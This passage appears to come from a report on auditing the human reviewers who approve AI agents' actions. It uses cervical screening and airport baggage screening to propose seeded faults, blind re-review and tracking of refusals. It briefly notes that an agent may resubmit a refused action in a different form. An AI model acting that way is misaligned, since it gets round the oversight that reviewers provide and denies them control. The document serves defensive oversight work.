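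It is unknown whether the supervision measure used by Kashner and colleagues is a valid measure of checking. They studied one clinic and measured neither the quality of supervision nor patient outcomes. They also had no data on whether attendings read the chart or examined the patient separately, so their measure missed any independent checks of this kind. A later Department of Veterans Affairs research grant, listed on Grantome, still described the field as having no scientifically validated instrument for the intensity of supervision. It proposed to test an automated version of the measure.

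### Change rates and refusals

The rate at which a reviewer changes the AI's output is more informative if the organisation also knows how often the AI is wrong. To measure this, someone other than the reviewer has to redo a random sample of the AI's work from the raw data, because the reviewer's own corrections leave out the errors the reviewer missed. In Ghanem's view, an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That conclusion requires a large enough number of cases. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer will have nothing to correct in 37% of batches of 100, but in fewer than 1% of batches of 500.

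Reviewers can raise their change rate by rewording the AI's output without correcting it. The doctors who edited AI-drafted messages but left the mistakes in did this with no intent to deceive. The auditor should therefore count only changes that affect the result, and have someone judge whether each one was right.

Cervical screening offers a test of how well a change rate stands in for a catch rate. Screeners look for abnormal cells on slides, and the share of slides each screener calls abnormal is easy to count. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) compared that share with estimates of each screener's catch rate at a Montreal laboratory. The two were closely correlated (0.83) when the laboratory as a whole caught 85% of abnormal slides, but the correlation was only 0.28 when it caught 88%, and about zero among a group of screeners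 who together caught 95%. Apparently, the share called abnormal mainly reflects screeners' mistakes when there are many, and differences in their style when there are few. However, only 11 to 15 screeners took part, and the researchers had picked the last group for its high catch rate, which left little variation for any measure to predict.

Other substitutes have similar problems. Lei, Falcaro and colleagues (2025), in *Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection*, found 20 measures that European screening programmes use or have considered, but no measure had been adopted by every programme. Many of these measures look plausible but can give misleading results with routine data. For example, counting the cancers that cause symptoms after a negative screening takes years, and some of those cancers weren't there at the screening.

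The auditor should also check whether a sample of refused actions went ahead anyway. The agent may have resubmitted the action in a different form, or a manager may have approved it an hour later. If most refused actions go ahead, more attentive reviewers won't help. Reviewers can raise the share of refused actions that stay blocked by refusing trivial ones that nobody will fight for, so the sample should concentrate on refusals that mattered. Ghanem also suggests running drills to measure how long it takes to halt the system.

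### Reviewing approved work again

A second person can review a random sample of approvals without knowing what the first reviewer decided. Unlike the measures so far, this can find real errors that the first reviewer missed. The first reviewer can't easily game it if the auditor draws the sample after the approvals. The second reviewer should not know whose approvals they are checking, because they might overlook errors to avoid embarrassing a colleague.

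US law has long required a similar audit for cervical smears. Under the federal rules (eCFR), laboratories must re-examine at least 10% of the cases that screeners call negative, including some from high-risk patients, before reporting the results. When a patient turns out to have a serious abnormality, the laboratory must also recheck that patient's negative slides from the previous five years.

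The same rules limit each screener to 100 slides a day, spread over at least eight hours, or about five minutes per slide. This is a maximum, not a target. A supervisor sets a personal limit for each screener within it, based partly on the re-examined slides, and reassesses that limit at least every six months. In August 2026 New York State proposed a stricter maximum of 80 cervical slides, according to Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026). Limits are higher when a machine helps with the screening. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* lists 200 slides a day for one such device and 170 for another.

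Linking a person's caseload to their measured performance is a good idea that none of the Medicare or European rules on review adopts, but the measurement is poor. *The human false-negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) analysed a trial with 25,124 slides. People who re-examined negative slides missed 73% of the abnormal ones, more than three times the miss rate of the first screening. Part of the reason must be that slides missed once tend to be hard. The second readers may also have expected to find nothing, because someone had already called the slides negative.

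When second readers miss many errors, the first readers' catch rate looks higher than it is. Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 abnormal slides and its screeners catch 800. Second readers go over all the slides called negative and find 60 of the 200 misses, or 30%. If the laboratory assumes that those 60 are all the misses, it will calculate a catch rate of 800 out of 860, or 93%, but the true rate is 80%. This is roughly what happens in practice. Renshaw and colleagues report that most US laboratories claim catch rates well above 95%, while large blinded studies find about 80%.

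If the laboratory knew that its second readers catch only 30% of misses, it could divide the 60 they found by 0.3 to work out that there were 200. To learn that rate, it has to test the second readers as well. At least two laboratories in Wales did so by slipping known positive slides into the pile for re-examination, according to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme.

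The Montreal laboratory tested its second readers by having them read slides first. One screener looked at each slide for 45 to 90 seconds and recorded a verdict, and another then examined it fully without knowing that verdict. Because the quick reader had also seen the abnormal slides that the full examination caught, the laboratory could estimate how many the quick reader missed and correct for those misses. Individual screeners' catch rates ranged from 64% to 100%. Some of that range may be luck, since one screener handled only 281 slides, of which perhaps nine were abnormal. The method also cannot count abnormal slides that both readers miss, so its corrected figures are probably still a little high.

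### False weapons in airport baggage

Seeded faults measure the catch rate most directly, because the auditor knows where each one is. Most of the world's airports use them in baggage screening. Software projects a false image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that this happens on between 1% and 4% of bags. If the screener doesn't respond in time, a message reveals the false image. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that screeners also get a message when they spot a false image or raise an alarm on a bag without one.

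The false images keep screeners in practice and make threats less rare, which should make screeners less likely to miss them. Using the images to score individual screeners takes more care. A knife seen edge-on or under a laptop is much harder to find than one lying flat in an empty bag, so a screener who happens to get harder images will score worse. Hofer and Schwaninger therefore recommend a large, representative library of images and scores that pool a lot of data. Nobody can fully check whether the scores predict detection of real bombs, because screeners see almost none.

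### What 60 seeded faults can show

Suppose a reviewer catches 48 of 60 seeded faults, or 80%. The 95% interval runs from about 68% to 88%, so the reviewer might be missing anywhere from one fault in eight to nearly one in three. Even a reviewer who catches all 60 could have a miss rate of up to about 5%.

Comparing reviewers takes many more seeded faults. An auditor needs about 290 for each reviewer to have a good chance of telling one who catches 80% of faults from one who catches 70%. Small tests can therefore pass weak reviewers and fail good ones. Cervical screeners in the United States must pass a yearly test with 10 slides and a pass mark of 90%, according to eCFR's *Title 42*. If each slide counted as right or wrong, a screener who gets 80% right in the long run would pass 38% of the time, and one who gets 95% right would fail 9% of the time.

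The auditor also needs correct cases for comparison, to expose a reviewer who scores 60 of 60 by refusing everything.

### Splitting the results

An overall catch rate can conceal a serious weakness. The 60 faults might break down like this, in an invented example.

| Type of fault | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount or recipient | 29 of 30 | 97% | 83–99% |
| Action beyond the user's instructions | 15 of 18 | 83% | 61–94% |
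| Important fact missing from the summary | 4 of 12 | 33% | 14–61% |
| All | 48 of 60 | 80% | 68–88% |

The last type is clearly a problem, even with only 12 faults. The 80% catch rate also depends on the mix of faults the auditor chose. If half of the AI's real errors are missing facts and the rest are split evenly between the first two types, the same reviewer would catch only about 62% of them.

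Time of day and caseload also matter, and they can interact. In a field study of airport screeners described by CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, detection of false images began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, then fell faster as the shift went on. An auditor who looked at only time or only workload could miss much of that decline by averaging over the other. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of continuous work, according to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, but few approval queues for AI agents have such a limit.

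To make these comparisons fair, software should place the faults at random times. If all the late faults happen to be subtle, the results will look like fatigue. The auditor should also choose in advance which subgroups to compare, because someone who checks 20 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level should expect one to look unusual by chance.

### Objections to seeded faults

Seeded faults may not resemble real ones. Airports that test baggage screeners with fake threat images have this problem too, and *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) recommends ways to improve the method by taking the characteristics of the images into account. For AI agents, the best source of seeded faults is probably the agent's own past errors, especially those that a reviewer approved and someone found later. These still leave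 out errors that nobody has found. The auditor can compare the catch rate on seeded faults with the results of blind re-review, and if reviewers do much worse on real errors, the seeded ones are too easy.

Reviewers may also learn to tell seeded faults from real errors, perhaps because the customer names look made up or because colleagues warn one another. Ghanem recommends keeping test sets confidential and rotating them. To check whether seeded faults are recognizable, an auditor can mix them with real errors and ask people outside the team to identify which are seeded. If they do better than chance, the reviewers probably can too. A higher catch rate on reused faults than on new ones would also suggest that reviewers recognize them.

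Reviewers may try harder during an audit, so an organisation that seeds faults for only one month a year measures how people review in that month. Seeding faults all year gives a detection rate that applies to ordinary work. Reviewers should know that seeded faults exist, but not when to expect them.

The most serious objection is that a missed fault could do real harm. Unlike a false weapon on a screener's monitor, a false payment request might lead to a real payment. The software that carries out the agent's actions should identify each seeded request and block it, whatever the reviewer decides. Straight after the decision, it should tell the reviewer about the test and remove the request before anyone else can act on it. It should do this even when the reviewer catches the fault, because a colleague might otherwise investigate a customer who doesn't exist. The team should test this process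 before using it live. Where other people might act on a fault before the software can withdraw it, as in a patient's live record, the auditor should use a separate copy.

### An audit protocol

The protocol below fits a team that reviews about 20 agent actions a day. The numbers are starting points, not established standards.

1. Before collecting any results, list the types of serious error and set the lowest acceptable catch rate for each. Name the person who must act if the team falls short.
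2. Time competent reviewers on cases with known faults to set a minimum. Each month, count the approvals below it and those where nobody opened the raw data.
3. Add one seeded fault a day at a random time, along with some correct test cases. This produces 60 faults in 12 weeks.
4. Each month, have someone outside the team blindly review a random sample of approvals, with a few known faults mixed in to test the second reviewer.
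5. Follow the important refusals to see whether the action stayed stopped.
6. Every 12 weeks, compare the results with the table.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The catch rate is acceptable early in a session or on quiet days, but not late or on busy ones | Fewer cases: lower the daily limit or shorten sessions |
| Reviewers miss one type of fault at all hours, or rarely open the raw data | Redesign what the reviewer sees |
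| Refused actions go ahead anyway | Redesign who has the final say |
| One reviewer does clearly worse than the others | Retrain that person and have someone else check their approvals |
| The interval includes the lowest acceptable rate | Keep seeding until the answer is clear |
| The catch rate stays too low after these changes, and reviewers stop almost nothing that automated screening misses | Remove the step once a replacement is running |

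Cervical screening offers a precedent for responding to a weak reviewer. A screener who fails the yearly test takes another within 45 days of the notice. After a second failure, the laboratory must retrain the screener and have someone re-examine all their slides until the screener passes a longer test. After a third, the screener must stop working on cervical slides until they have completed at least 35 hours of further education and passed another test.

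Removing the step altogether requires the most evidence. The organisation should measure how often reviewers catch faults that automated screening has missed, and base its decision on the top of the confidence interval. If reviewers catch none of 10 such faults, their true catch rate could still be as high as 26%, which might be well worth having. Anthropic's testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that its classifier missed, which puts their true rate at no more than about 11%. An organisation with a similar result can reasonably remove the step if even an 11% catch rate would not justify the reviewers' time.
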